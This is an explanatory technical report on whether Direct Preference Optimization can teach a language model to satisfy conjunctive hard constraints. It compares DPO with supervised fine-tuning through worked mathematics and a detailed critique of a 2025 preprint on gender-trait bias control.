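# Can Pairwise Preference Training Make a Language Model Meet Several Requirements at Once?

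## What is a hard conjunctive constraint, and how do the two training methods work?

A large language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next piece of text, drawing one, and repeating. Together, these steps determine the probability of each possible answer to a prompt. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, then on smaller, more carefully chosen data to make the answers they want more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or a program has marked one as better. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a widely used form of preference training.

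Developers often want an answer to meet several requirements at once, with no credit for meeting only some of them. Researchers disagree about whether preference training can teach this. In *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, Mahesh (2025) trained a model with each method on a two-part requirement. The DPO version met it in under 5% of its outputs, and Mahesh concluded that preference signals "encode ranking, not logical conjunctions". The question matters because some rules for models are absolute. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), for instance, counts an output as correct only if it satisfies every applicable instruction. But much training feedback is comparative, partly because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) noted in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which introduced DPO.

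### Constraints, compliance and partial success

A hard constraint is a yes/no function of an output. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, write it as b(y), which equals 1 if the output y is acceptable and 0 if it is not. A conjunctive constraint is the product of several such functions. With two requirements, A and B:

b(y) = A(y) × B(y)

The product is 1 only when both factors are 1, so a single failure makes it 0, however good the output is otherwise. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, use this product to decide which sampled answers may serve as positive examples. A language model writes each checking function, and they keep it if it runs and gets more than 80% of six test cases right, which means at least five. So the b used in training may differ somewhat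 from the rule its designers intended.

In this report, "hard" means only that a constraint allows no partial credit. The word also has a second meaning in this literature. *VerIF* (2025) calls a constraint hard if simple rules or code can check it, such as length or the presence of a keyword, and soft if checking it requires understanding meaning, such as style. A requirement about style can still be hard in this report's sense if someone settles on a yes/no test for it.

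Compliance is the share of a model's outputs for which b(y) = 1, or equivalently the expected value of b. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (2020) expresses a constraint that every output must meet by requiring this expected value to be exactly 1. A partial success, meaning an output that satisfies only some of the requirements, adds nothing to compliance.

The rate of full compliance can be far below the rate at which a model meets individual requirements. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) measured both rates for fifteen models, using prompts with one to twelve requirements that a program could check. GPT-5.5, the best of the fifteen, met 79.8% of the individual requirements and satisfied 64.2% of the prompts in full. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4% and satisfied 12.4%. The difference grows with the number of requirements.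 At eight, the models together passed about 41% of individual checks and 5.7% of whole prompts. Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying a whole prompt is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each requirement. She also used a graded score, on which a 48-word text with a target of 50 words earns about 0.96, though it fails the strict measure.

### An example with four outcomes

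The running example in this report is Mahesh's task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The nurse was". The sentence must contain at least one agentic word (trait A: ambitious, confident, decisive and seven others) and at least one communal word (trait B: caring, supportive, loyal and seven others). Each trait is an OR over ten words, and an AND joins the two, so any of 100 pairings of an agentic word with a communal word satisfies the constraint. Logicians call an AND of ORs conjunctive normal form. *NeuroLogic Decoding* (2020), a method that steers word choice while a model is writing, takes its word constraints in that form.

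Suppose that the reference model, meaning the frozen starting model against which training measures change, produces the four possible outcomes at these rates:

| The sentence contains | Example | Reference model | Filtered distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | The nurse was confident and caring on every shift. | 1% | 100% |
| A only | The nurse was confident and decisive on every shift. | 9% | 0% |
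| B only | The nurse was caring and loyal to every patient. | 10% | 0% |
| Neither | The nurse was late again for the morning shift. | 80% | 0% |

The percentages are illustrative but plausible. LLaMA-4 Scout, one of the models Mahesh measured without further training, used a trait word in about 20% of its sentences and almost never used one of each kind.

Compliance here is 1%, and another 19% of outputs are partial successes. If the rule had been A OR B, 20% of outputs would have passed. The gap between compliance with the two rules can be much larger. If a training method turned every "neither" sentence into an "A only" sentence, compliance with the OR rule would rise from 20% to 100%, while compliance with the AND rule would stay at 1%.

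### The filtered distribution

A model can satisfy a hard constraint perfectly and be of no use, for example by writing the same balanced sentence every time. Kim and colleagues therefore set a stricter target: a distribution that always complies and otherwise departs from the reference model as little as possible. They call it the gold model; "filtered distribution" is the more descriptive name. Its formula is

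g(y) = ref(y) × b(y) / c

where ref(y) is the probability of y under the reference model and c is the reference model's compliance, 0.01 in the example. Every sentence that fails gets probability zero, and every balanced sentence becomes 100 times as probable as before. All the mass now sits on what used to be 1% of outputs. Within that 1% the proportions do not change: if the reference model wrote "confident and caring" twice as often as "decisive and loyal", so does g.

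"As little as possible" has an exact sense, which DPO also relies on. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, of a distribution p from a distribution q is

KL(p ‖ q) = average of log( p(y) / q(y) ), over outputs y drawn from p

The KL divergence is zero when p and q are identical and grows as p puts more probability on outputs that are rare under q. The order of p and q matters. Kim and colleagues prove that among all distributions that always comply, g has the smallest KL from the reference model, and that this KL is −log c. In the example, this is −log 0.01, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms. For a rule that the reference model obeyed half the time, it would be about 0.7.

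You can draw from g by sampling the reference model and discarding failures, which in the example takes an average of 100 attempts per accepted sentence. Real constraints can require even more. When Kim and colleagues required the word "amazing" in 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small open model, only 0.23% of samples passed.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT takes a set of compliant examples and adjusts the model to make them more probable. Writing π for the model in training:

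SFT loss = − average of log π(y), over example answers y

If the examples are drawn from g, the expected loss equals the entropy of g plus KL(g ‖ π). Training cannot change the entropy, so reducing the expected loss means moving π towards g, and the loss is lowest when π = g. At the start of training, π is the reference model and the loss exceeds its minimum by the 4.6 computed above.

That excess also gives a lower bound on compliance. A theorem of Kim and colleagues implies that KL(g ‖ π) is at least −log of the compliance of π, so a model whose loss is within 0.1 of the minimum complies at least 90% of the time. This bound applies to the true average loss over g, so it does not cover a model that reaches a low loss on a few hundred examples by memorising them.

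The SFT loss has no term for failing sentences. They lose probability only because training raises the probability of compliant sentences, and the probabilities of all outputs must sum to one.

At a pass rate of 1%, collecting 750 examples by filtering would take about 75,000 draws. Mahesh instead generated 750 sentences from 18 templates. Training then targets the distribution of these template sentences, which is fully compliant but resembles the reference model's own writing less than g does.

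### Direct Preference Optimization

DPO begins with an assumption about where preferences come from. Suppose every answer has a hidden score r(y), called its reward. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons, makes the chance that one answer beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

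Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the chance.

Before DPO, the usual way to use such comparisons was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs, then trained the language model to produce answers with high reward while penalising distance from the reference model. The goal was to maximise

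average of r(y) over outputs of π, minus β × KL(π ‖ ref)

The penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The setting β (beta) controls how strongly the model is penalized for moving away from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in a few lines. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log( π(y) / ref(y) ) − r(y)/β. The reward term can move inside the logarithm, so that the quantity to average becomes log( π(y) / [ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)] ). The expression in square brackets does not sum to one over all outputs, but dividing it by its own sum, Z, makes it a proper distribution:

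opt(y) = ref(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

The objective is then KL(π ‖ opt) − log Z. Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is opt. Its probabilities are the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescaled to sum to 1.

The effect of a given reward depends on β. If a sentence with both traits earns a reward of 1 and any other sentence earns 0, the best model with β = 1 produces both traits in only 2.7% of its outputs, up from 1% before training. With β = 0.1, the same reward gives 99.6%. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* makes the related point that a KL-penalised reward balances reward against distance from the original model and is not explicitly designed to satisfy a constraint.

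In practice nobody can compute Z, which is a sum over every possible answer. DPO gets rid of it by running the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β × log( opt(y) / ref(y) ) + β × log Z

and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term β × log Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability that contains nothing except the language model and the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues replace opt with the model in training and fit it to the pairs directly, by maximum likelihood:

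margin = log( π(chosen) / ref(chosen) ) − log( π(rejected) / ref(rejected) )

DPO loss = − average of log σ( β × margin ), over preference pairs

The margin is how much the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has grown since training began. Training requires no reward model and no sampling.

In an example pair, "confident and caring" is the chosen answer and "confident and decisive" is the rejected one. Before the first update, π equals the reference model, so the margin is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the chosen sentence and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With Rafailov and colleagues' default of β = 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.63, so training still pushes considerably to widen the margin. The loss depends only on the margin, so it doesn't determine how probable either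 sentence ends up.

The reference model thus sets the zero point for every pair, and beta sets how far from it the model should go. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that if a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, a perfectly trained model's ratio of chosen to rejected probability is its reference value times (α / (1 − α)) to the power 1/β. If three in four raters prefer the chosen answer, the multiplier is 3 at β = 1 and about 59,000 at β = 0.1. If every rater would always prefer it, as with a rule that a program checks, the multiplier is infinite. The derivation gives DPO and RLHF the same optimum, though Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that this holds only where the reference model does not favour the rejected answers too strongly.

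### Where the pairs come from, and the order of training

Training data is on-policy when the model in its current state generates the answers, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, such as a person, a template, another model, or an earlier version of the same model. Reinforcement learning is normally on-policy because it generates new answers during training. DPO normally trains on a fixed set of pairs, so Chen and colleagues class it as off-policy. The distinction is not sharp. In the standard DPO recipe, the reference model generates both answers in each pair, so the data is on-policy at the first step and becomes less so as training changes the model. Online versions of DPO generate new pairs during training, and Li and colleagues test one of these alongside standard DPO.

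Sampling pairs is wasteful when the conjunction is rare. When two sentences are sampled from the example's reference model, exactly one is balanced about 2% of the time. In 98% of pairs both sentences fail, so a strict pass/fail check can't rank them. Developers can construct pairs instead, as Mahesh did with 750 that each set a balanced sentence against an unbalanced one. Such pairs all contain the relevant contrast, but they are off-policy.

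SFT usually comes first, and the resulting model serves as both the starting point for DPO and its frozen reference. If no SFT model is available, Rafailov and colleagues make one by fine-tuning on the chosen answers, which reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the source of the pairs. Chen and colleagues report that some developers fine-tune on the chosen answers anyway before using the same pairs for preference training. In the example, an SFT stage on balanced sentences would raise the 1% before DPO began, and DPO would then measure its margins from that higher level. A test of DPO on a model that has never trained on compliant examples is therefore much harder to pass than a test of the usual two-stage recipe.

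## What did the experiment that found DPO failing test?

Mahesh's claim about preference training came out of a study of gender stereotypes. Language models tend to describe nurses as kind and engineers as assertive. Mahesh argues that removing stereotyped words is not enough, because a fair description of any worker needs both agentic and communal traits. Reducing bias therefore becomes a conjunctive constraint. Mahesh wrote the paper, a single-author preprint from October 2025, at the University of California, Los Angeles, under the mentorship of Kai-Wei Chang. It compares six ways of meeting the constraint. Two of them, SFT and DPO, retrain the same model on the same number of examples, and the paper's subtitle, "Preference Learning Fails, Supervision Succeeds", is based on the difference between their results.

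### The task and the training data

Every model had to complete a sentence beginning "The nurse was" in natural English, in 8 to 15 words, and then do the same for 19 other occupations. Mahesh left the rule about traits out of the prompt, so a model would follow it reliably only if training or the decoding method had taught or enforced it. Fifteen of the occupations appeared in the training data. Mahesh held back the other five to test whether a trained model would apply the rule to occupations it had not been trained on, but the paper reports no separate score for them.

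Scoring only matches words against the two lists of ten. "The nurse was determined and kind to everyone on the ward" fails because neither adjective is on either list. "The nurse was neither confident nor caring that morning" passes because both adjectives are listed, even though the sentence says the nurse had neither trait.

Mahesh used LLaMA-3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters already trained to follow instructions, for both SFT and DPO. The training used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes all the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. The correction to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, whose narrow dimension, called the "rank", was 8 here. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix in this model holds about 16.8 million numbers, while its rank-8 correction has only 65,536. Mahesh applied corrections to the four kinds of matrix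 in the model's attention layers, which made 6.8 million trainable numbers, or 0.08% of the model. SFT reached almost perfect compliance with corrections of this size, so they are large enough to hold the rule, and their size does not explain DPO's low score.

The SFT data had 750 template sentences, 50 for each training occupation. One template is "The [occupation] was [agentic] and [communal] in their work." DPO used 750 pairs. One chosen answer is "ambitious and caring in their innovative designs", and one rejected answer is "ambitious and driven to create bold structures", which has two agentic words and no communal one. The paper does not report how many rejected answers had one trait and how many had neither.

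The experiment ran each method three times, each time with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. Each run took three to four hours on a single graphics processor.

### What each method produced

Mahesh scored 72,561 outputs across all the methods. In the table below, "Distinct word pairs" counts how many of the 100 possible pairings of one agentic word and one communal word appeared. Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency. Lower values mean the text was more predictable to another language model.

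| Method and model | Both traits | One trait only | Neither | Distinct word pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, LLaMA-3.1 8B | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 100 | 67.8 |
| DPO, LLaMA-3.1 8B | 4.5% | 29.2% | 66.3% | 24 | 76.8 |
| Nullspace projection, LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.1% | 4.8% | 95.1% | 4 | 33.6 |
| Ctrl-G with the AND rule, GPT-2 Large | 100% | 0% | 0% | 13 | 29.5 |
| Ctrl-G with the OR rule, GPT-2 Large | 0% | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0 | 20.3 |
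| Prompt only, GPT-4o | 0% | 12.8% | 87.2% | 0 | about 65 |
| Prompt only, LLaMA-4 Scout | 0% | 20.3% | 79.7% | 0 | about 65 |
| Prompt only, LLaMA-3.3 70B | 0% | 18.0% | 82.0% | 0 | 110.9 |

The difference between SFT and DPO is far too large to be noise. The worst SFT run complied 99.66% of the time and the best DPO run 5.26%. DPO's partial successes more often had only an agentic trait (18.4% of its outputs) than only a communal one (10.9%).

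Nullspace projection edits a model's internal representations without retraining it. Mahesh trained a simple classifier to tell masculine from feminine words, using 39 pairs such as "king" and "queen", and deleted the direction in the model's final layer that the classifier relied on. Repeating this 23 to 26 times left almost no gender signal for a classifier to find. The edited model rarely used trait words of either kind, and Mahesh interprets this as overcorrection. The method does not train the model to use trait words, so its near-zero compliance is unsurprising.

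Ctrl-G is a decoding method that steers the choice of each word so that the finished sentence satisfies a rule. Mahesh ran it once with the AND rule and once with the OR rule. Under the OR rule, 99.7% of sentences complied, but none of them had both traits. Mahesh uses this result to show how important it is to write the rule correctly, since Ctrl-G enforces exactly the rule it is given.

The prompt-only rows show what three untrained models do by default. Mahesh never asked these models for both traits, so the rows don't show whether prompting works. A sixth method, generate-and-filter, kept only outputs with at least one listed word. Every output that passes this filter satisfies the OR rule by definition, yet Mahesh reports OR compliance of 12.75% for GPT-4o after filtering, almost the same as before. That figure looks like the share of drafts that passed the filter. Mahesh concludes that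 filtering cannot correct a skewed model, but a filter for the AND rule would keep only compliant sentences, though it would discard very many drafts.

### Discrepancies in the figures

The paper has small inconsistencies in its figures, none of which affects the 95-point gap between SFT and DPO. For DPO, the abstract gives 4.53% with a spread of 0.82 points across seeds, while the body gives 4.51% with a spread of 0.66. The three runs (4.60%, 3.66% and 5.26%) average 4.51%. For SFT, both places give 99.87%, but the three runs (99.66%, 99.86% and 100%) average 99.84%. Mahesh also writes that only 20 of 15,000 SFT outputs lacked both kinds of trait, but by the paper's breakdown about 5 did, and 20 is close to the total number of failures of all kinds.

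The prompt-only results contain a more important discrepancy. The methods section gives 100 outputs per model, but 100 outputs cannot yield a figure such as 12.81%. It is therefore unclear how many outputs these rows are based on and what the zeros in the first column mean. A model that produced no balanced sentence in 100 attempts could still have a true rate as high as about 3%, while one that produced none in 2,000 almost certainly has a true rate below 0.2%.

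### Diversity and fluency

SFT used the listed words almost evenly. Mahesh measured the entropy of its outputs at 3.28 bits, close to the maximum of about 3.32, which is reached when all ten words in a list are equally common. The outputs also covered all 100 word pairs. These results rule out one shortcut, repeating a single balanced sentence. Mahesh also takes them as a sign that the model learned how traits combine and did not memorise templates. But if a program generated the training sentences by filling slots evenly, a model that imitated them closely would show the same even spread.

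Ctrl-G came close to doing that. Its 10,000 compliant sentences used only 13 word pairs, mostly variations on "confident and caring". Mahesh attributes this partly to beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations at each step. The outputs were then also ranked by probability, which would further favour stock phrases. A different sampling method might have produced more variety under the same rule.

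According to the abstract, Ctrl-G severely reduces fluency, but the perplexities do not support this. Ctrl-G's perplexity under the AND rule was 29.5, much better than SFT's 67.8. That comparison is unfair to SFT, because GPT-2 Large generated the Ctrl-G sentences and, according to the results section, also scored every method's fluency. A model's own most probable sentences will tend to have low perplexity when that model scores them. Perplexity therefore cannot show which method wrote better English here, and a human rating would have been more informative.

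Mahesh also infers from DPO's perplexity of 76.8 that preference training can't teach a model to meet several requirements at once without threatening fluency. But the three DPO runs ranged from 57.5 to 94.5, and SFT's average is well within that range. The DPO run with the best perplexity also had the highest compliance, which is the opposite of what a trade-off would produce, though three runs are too few to establish a pattern.

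The paper's reference for Ctrl-G is also wrong. Mahesh credits the method to Zhou and colleagues, under a title that includes the name Ctrl-G, but Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*. Their results also give a better picture of how the method affects writing quality, and suggest that enforcing a conjunction need not make the writing worse. On a standard benchmark, a model must write a sentence using three to five given keywords, each in any grammatical form, so the rule is an AND of ORs like the one in Mahesh's task. With GPT-2 Large, Ctrl-G satisfied every constraint and scored 31.5 on BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with reference sentences, against 29.0 for the best of the other methods they compared.

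### The explanation in the paper

Mahesh traces DPO's failure to its loss function. The loss compares two answers, so it rewards favoring balanced sentences over unbalanced ones but doesn't require every sentence to be balanced. A model could lower the loss by making balanced sentences slightly more likely while most of its output stayed unbalanced. SFT instead gives the model complete examples of balanced sentences to imitate. Mahesh therefore concludes that no method based on pairwise preferences can teach a conjunction, and that explicit positive examples are required.

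Mahesh gives a second, more psychological explanation. Most of DPO's outputs contained neither trait, and the rest contained one trait more often than both. Mahesh infers that the model was attracted to each trait on its own but avoided combining them, and fell back on safe, neutral text.

The two accounts make different predictions, and the published percentages can be used to check the second. When the balanced sentences are added to the partial successes, 22.9% of DPO's outputs had an agentic word and 15.4% had a communal one. If the two kinds of word occurred independently, about 3.5% of sentences would have contained both, and 4.5% did. The calculation is rough because these percentages are averages over seeds and occupations, but it gives no sign that the model avoided mixing traits. Compliance was low because the model seldom used either kind of word.

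The claim that DPO retreated to neutral text has a similar problem. Two thirds of DPO's outputs had no trait word, but the share was 80% to 87% for the three untrained models. If LLaMA-3.1 8B started out similar to those models, DPO made its outputs less neutral.

The first account, about what a pairwise loss conveys, is the more serious one. Part of it concerns whether a ranking can express an AND, which is a question of logic that this experiment cannot settle. Mahesh's shorthand for the claim is that "A AND B" cannot be learned from preferences of the form "A over not-A". The training pairs, however, ranked a sentence that had both traits over one that did not have both. The experiment can still provide evidence on whether DPO failed for the reason Mahesh gives, but its design does not rule out several other explanations.

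### What the design cannot show

The most important number Mahesh leaves out is how often LLaMA-3.1 8B complied before training. If it produced balanced sentences 0.1% of the time, DPO multiplied that rate by 45 but started from very little. If it produced them 4% of the time, DPO did almost nothing. These failures would need different remedies. The three other untrained models produced no balanced sentences, which makes the first case more likely, but they are different models, and two of them are much larger. The missing baseline also weakens the verdict on nullspace projection, because nobody can tell how many trait words it removed without knowing how many there were before.

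Mahesh does not show whether DPO learned the ranking, either. He writes that the training loss converged, but gives no value for it and does not report how often the trained model favoured the balanced answer in a pair. The paper's explanation holds only if the model learned to prefer balanced sentences but did not carry that preference over to its writing. If the model had hardly learned the preference, the problem would be too little training. Mahesh also did not track whether the chosen answers became more probable, which matters because DPO can lower their probability even as its loss improves.

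The DPO model may have been trained too little. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 0.0002 for SFT and 0.00005 for DPO. Both methods went through their 750 examples three times in batches of 16, or about 141 updates. Mahesh used the optimiser AdamW, which makes the size of each update depend mainly on the learning rate and much less on how steep the loss is. After the same number of updates, the DPO run could therefore have moved its weights roughly a quarter as far. Mahesh describes the two methods as having the same data and computation, which is about right in terms of examples and hours but doesn't make the amount of learning equal.

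There are good reasons to use a lower learning rate for DPO, and other developers go much lower than Mahesh. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a DPO stage with a learning rate of 0.000001, a fiftieth of Mahesh's, and the same beta of 0.1. But that stage used more than 100,000 pairs, while Mahesh used 750. The report says that contrasting chosen with rejected answers taught the model the constraints in instructions, and it names length control as a representative success. This does not refute Mahesh, because length is a single property and the model had already been through SFT. But it suggests that 750 pairs may provide too little training at conservative settings.

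Mahesh tried only one value of beta, the setting that scales the margin. A fair test of DPO would vary beta, the learning rate and the number of pairs. If compliance stayed near 5% across these settings, the case that DPO has a built-in limit would be much stronger.

Mahesh also skipped the usual SFT stage and applied DPO directly to a model that had probably almost never written a balanced sentence. The experiment therefore tested DPO as a replacement for SFT. It doesn't show whether DPO would help, harm or make no difference after SFT had raised compliance.

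The training text may have differed too. Mahesh does not say whether the SFT sentences were the chosen answers from the pairs, and the published examples look different. A cleaner comparison would run SFT on the 750 chosen answers. DPO's only extra information would then be the rejected answers, and any remaining gap would come from the method and its settings.

Mahesh could also have tested whether the conjunction caused the failure by training DPO on a single trait, with agentic sentences chosen over sentences that had no agentic word. If compliance with that simple rule had also stopped at 20% or 30%, the cause would not be the conjunction but that DPO under these settings does not raise the frequency of any trait very far. There is some sign of this in the percentages above, since even the more common trait appeared in fewer than a quarter of DPO's outputs. According to Mahesh, the code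 and data are public, and these additional runs would take only three to four hours each.

### How demanding the test was for SFT

SFT's score also needs care, because the templates drew their trait words from the same two lists that Mahesh used for scoring. A model that learned to copy the templates would pass nearly every time. Mahesh credits the model with deducing new combinations of synonyms and syntax, but the score cannot detect synonyms because it counts only the twenty listed words, which SFT had trained on. The five held-out occupations make the test only a little harder, since the occupation is just a noun that fills a slot in the template.

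Some of the templates do not complete the prompt. For example, "The nurse was" cannot be followed by "The [agentic] and [communal] [occupation] built strong relationships". If the trained model wrote sentences like this, it would have ignored the instruction and still received a full compliance score, because the score depends only on whether trait words appear.

The 99.9% result shows that 750 examples can make a model reliably produce words from two fixed lists in response to one kind of prompt. This is useful to a developer who needs exactly that, and DPO as Mahesh ran it was no substitute. The result is weak evidence that SFT teaches the more general idea of describing someone as both capable and kind. A test with words that were absent from the templates, or with human judges, would have come closer to measuring this.

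### The extension to other methods

Mahesh extends the conclusion to "all pairwise preference-based alignment methods, including RLHF, IPO, and KTO", without testing any of the three. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, list IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), alongside DPO, among the many alternatives to RLHF that developers now choose between. KTO learns from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable and does not need pairs, so it falls outside Mahesh's category, and an argument about what pairs can convey does not apply to it.

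In RLHF, the reward model scores new answers that the language model writes during training, so a model that kept producing sentences with one trait could keep receiving low scores for them. In Mahesh's experiment, DPO used a fixed set of 750 pairs. The two methods can also differ in which model counts as best. Yang and colleagues construct a case in which the best model by RLHF's standard has a higher DPO loss than another model, so DPO's result there is a poor guide to what RLHF would do.

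Mahesh acknowledges some of these limits, noting that the study fine-tuned only one model, in English, on one kind of sentence, and that results may vary with other training pipelines. Mahesh still expects the main conclusion to generalise, arguing that it follows from the design of the objective functions. That argument is about the mathematics of the pairwise loss, so whether it is sound does not depend on how this model scored.

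## Why does a pairwise loss convey only relative preference?

Mahesh's first explanation for DPO's failure starts from the correct observation that, for each preference pair, the DPO loss depends on the model being trained only through the margin. Multiplying the probabilities of both answers by the same factor k changes each of the two logarithms in the margin by log k, and the changes cancel. The loss is therefore the same whether both answers have become likely or extremely unlikely, as long as the ratio of their probabilities is unchanged.

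The nurse example shows how much this leaves open. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each class of outcome as a single response, and suppose that every training pair sets "both traits" (chosen) against "A only" (rejected). Here are three models that training might reach:

| | Reference model | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits | 1% | 2% | 0.5% | 69% |
| A only | 9% | 0.9% | 0.225% | 31% |
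| B only or neither | 90% | 97.1% | 99.275% | 0% |
| Margin | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| DPO loss at beta = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| SFT loss on compliant examples | 4.61 | 3.91 | 5.30 | 0.37 |

In Model 1, the probability of the chosen response doubled and that of the rejected one fell to a tenth. In Model 2, the probability of the chosen response halved and that of the rejected one fell to a fortieth. In both models, the ratio of chosen to rejected probability rose 20-fold, so the margin is ln 20, or about 3.0, and the DPO loss is the same. But Model 1 complies 2% of the time and Model 2 only 0.5%, which is worse than before training. Model 3 has the highest compliance that this loss allows.

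Lowering the loss further does not guarantee compliance. A model that wrote balanced sentences 0.5% of the time and "A only" sentences 0.001% of the time would have a loss of 0.36, well below Model 3's, but would comply less than a hundredth as often.

### Where the level drops out

The gradient of the loss, which determines each training update, has the same property. Rafailov and colleagues show that it pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down with equal weight, β × σ(−β × margin). This widens the gap between the two log-probabilities but does not directly push their average up or down. The average can still change, because all answers share the same network weights and an update aimed at one answer changes others.

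*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this problem "likelihood underdetermination". The paper points out that the updates fade once the gap between the two answers is wide, even if both answers have become improbable. The loss then does not push their probabilities back up. Researchers have measured such falls in real training runs.

The cancellation also affects individual words, because the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The sentences "The nurse was confident and caring on every shift" and "The nurse was confident and decisive on every shift" are identical through "confident and", so those words cancel out of the margin. The margin depends only on the probabilities of "caring" and "decisive" after "confident and", and of the words that follow each. The loss on this pair therefore gives the model no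 direct reason to write "confident and".

This may help explain Mahesh's result. In the example pair he published, both answers begin with "ambitious and". A model trained on many such pairs could learn to finish a sentence about traits without learning to start one. That would be consistent with two thirds of the DPO model's outputs having no trait word. Mahesh does not report how many of the 750 pairs share an opening, so this is only a possibility.

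Changing the shape of the loss does not restore the level. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that DPO and IPO both depend on the model only through the same log-ratio. IPO penalises the squared distance between the margin and a fixed target, 1/(2β), so it limits how far the margin should widen. With β = 0.1 the target is 5, and all three models in the table miss it by the same amount. On this point, Mahesh's argument extends to IPO.

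A pairwise loss leaves absolute probabilities undetermined because the pairs don't cover every possible answer. Probabilities must sum to one, so if the comparisons connected every possible answer, the ratios between them would determine every probability. Hu and colleagues tested DPO with three possible responses and comparisons among all of them. At a very small beta, DPO moved almost all the probability to the best response. A language model has far more possible answers than any dataset can compare, so the probabilities of the remaining answers depend on how training generalises.

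### What SFT fixes, and what it costs

SFT does fix the level, because a model that fits the examples perfectly reproduces their distribution. If every example complies, every output does too. The last row of the table shows that the three models with equal DPO loss have different SFT losses. The SFT loss is higher for Model 2 than for the reference model because Model 2 writes fewer balanced sentences.

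However, the level depends on the examples, so it can be a poor one. Hu and colleagues use the same formula as a penalty to keep the trained model close to the reference model, averaging −log π(y) over samples from the reference model. Used alone on the nurse example, that loss would be lowest at 1% compliance. Likewise, if one in ten training sentences broke the rule, the ideal SFT model would break it one time in ten.

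SFT also trains the model to imitate everything else about the examples. A model that fitted Mahesh's template sentences perfectly would give zero probability to any other description of a confident and caring nurse, even though that description satisfies the constraint. A real model generalises beyond its examples, but the SFT loss does not reward it for doing so. DPO does not require this imitation, because a habit of style that the chosen and rejected answers share contributes little to the margin.

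Another drawback of SFT is that its data contains no failures. "Confident and decisive" is one word away from complying, but the SFT loss treats it like any other sentence outside the data, including nonsense. A preference pair can isolate the difference that matters by pairing the near miss with a sentence that passes.

### Scores without a pass mark

The loss conveys only relative preference because it uses the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts preferences from the difference between two answers' rewards. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also lead to the same best model under the RLHF objective, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes the prompt-only term. DPO can therefore be derived without knowing that term.

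A pairwise loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the scores don't show a developer which answers are acceptable. Suppose a sentence about a nurse scores 3 if it has both required traits, 0 if it has only one and −2 if it has neither. Adding 10 to all three scores, or subtracting 10, leaves the predicted comparisons unchanged. The shift can also differ between prompts. Suppose sentences about an engineer start with the same scores, and the nurse scores rise by 10 while the engineer scores fall by 10. A nurse sentence with only one trait then scores 10 and an engineer sentence with both scores −7, so no single threshold separates passes from failures across prompts.

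Developers can choose a zero point for the reward by convention, but the usual choices do not separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work shifted the rewards so that they averaged zero for each prompt, which puts zero at the average answer in the data. DPO's implicit reward, β × log( π(y) / ref(y) ), is zero when the trained model gives an answer the same probability as the reference model does. This reward is about +0.07 for a balanced sentence in Model 1 and −0.07 in Model 2, although whether the sentence meets the constraint does not depend on the model.

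Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a more general version of this limit in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They study an agent that passes through a series of states and collects rewards, whose discounted total is called the return. Even unlimited comparisons between complete trajectories, with Bradley-Terry noise, determine the returns only up to an added constant. This constant is the same for every starting state because trajectories from different starting states can be compared. Preference pairs for language models compare answers to the same prompt, so each prompt has its own unknown constant.

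Skalse and colleagues also show that the constant is no longer free if people can compare fragments of trajectories, including empty ones. An empty fragment has a return of zero by definition, so comparing another fragment with it reveals whether that fragment's return is positive or negative, and how far it is from zero. The closest equivalent for a language model would be to compare each answer with a fixed reference answer that only just passes, which ordinary preference pairs don't include.

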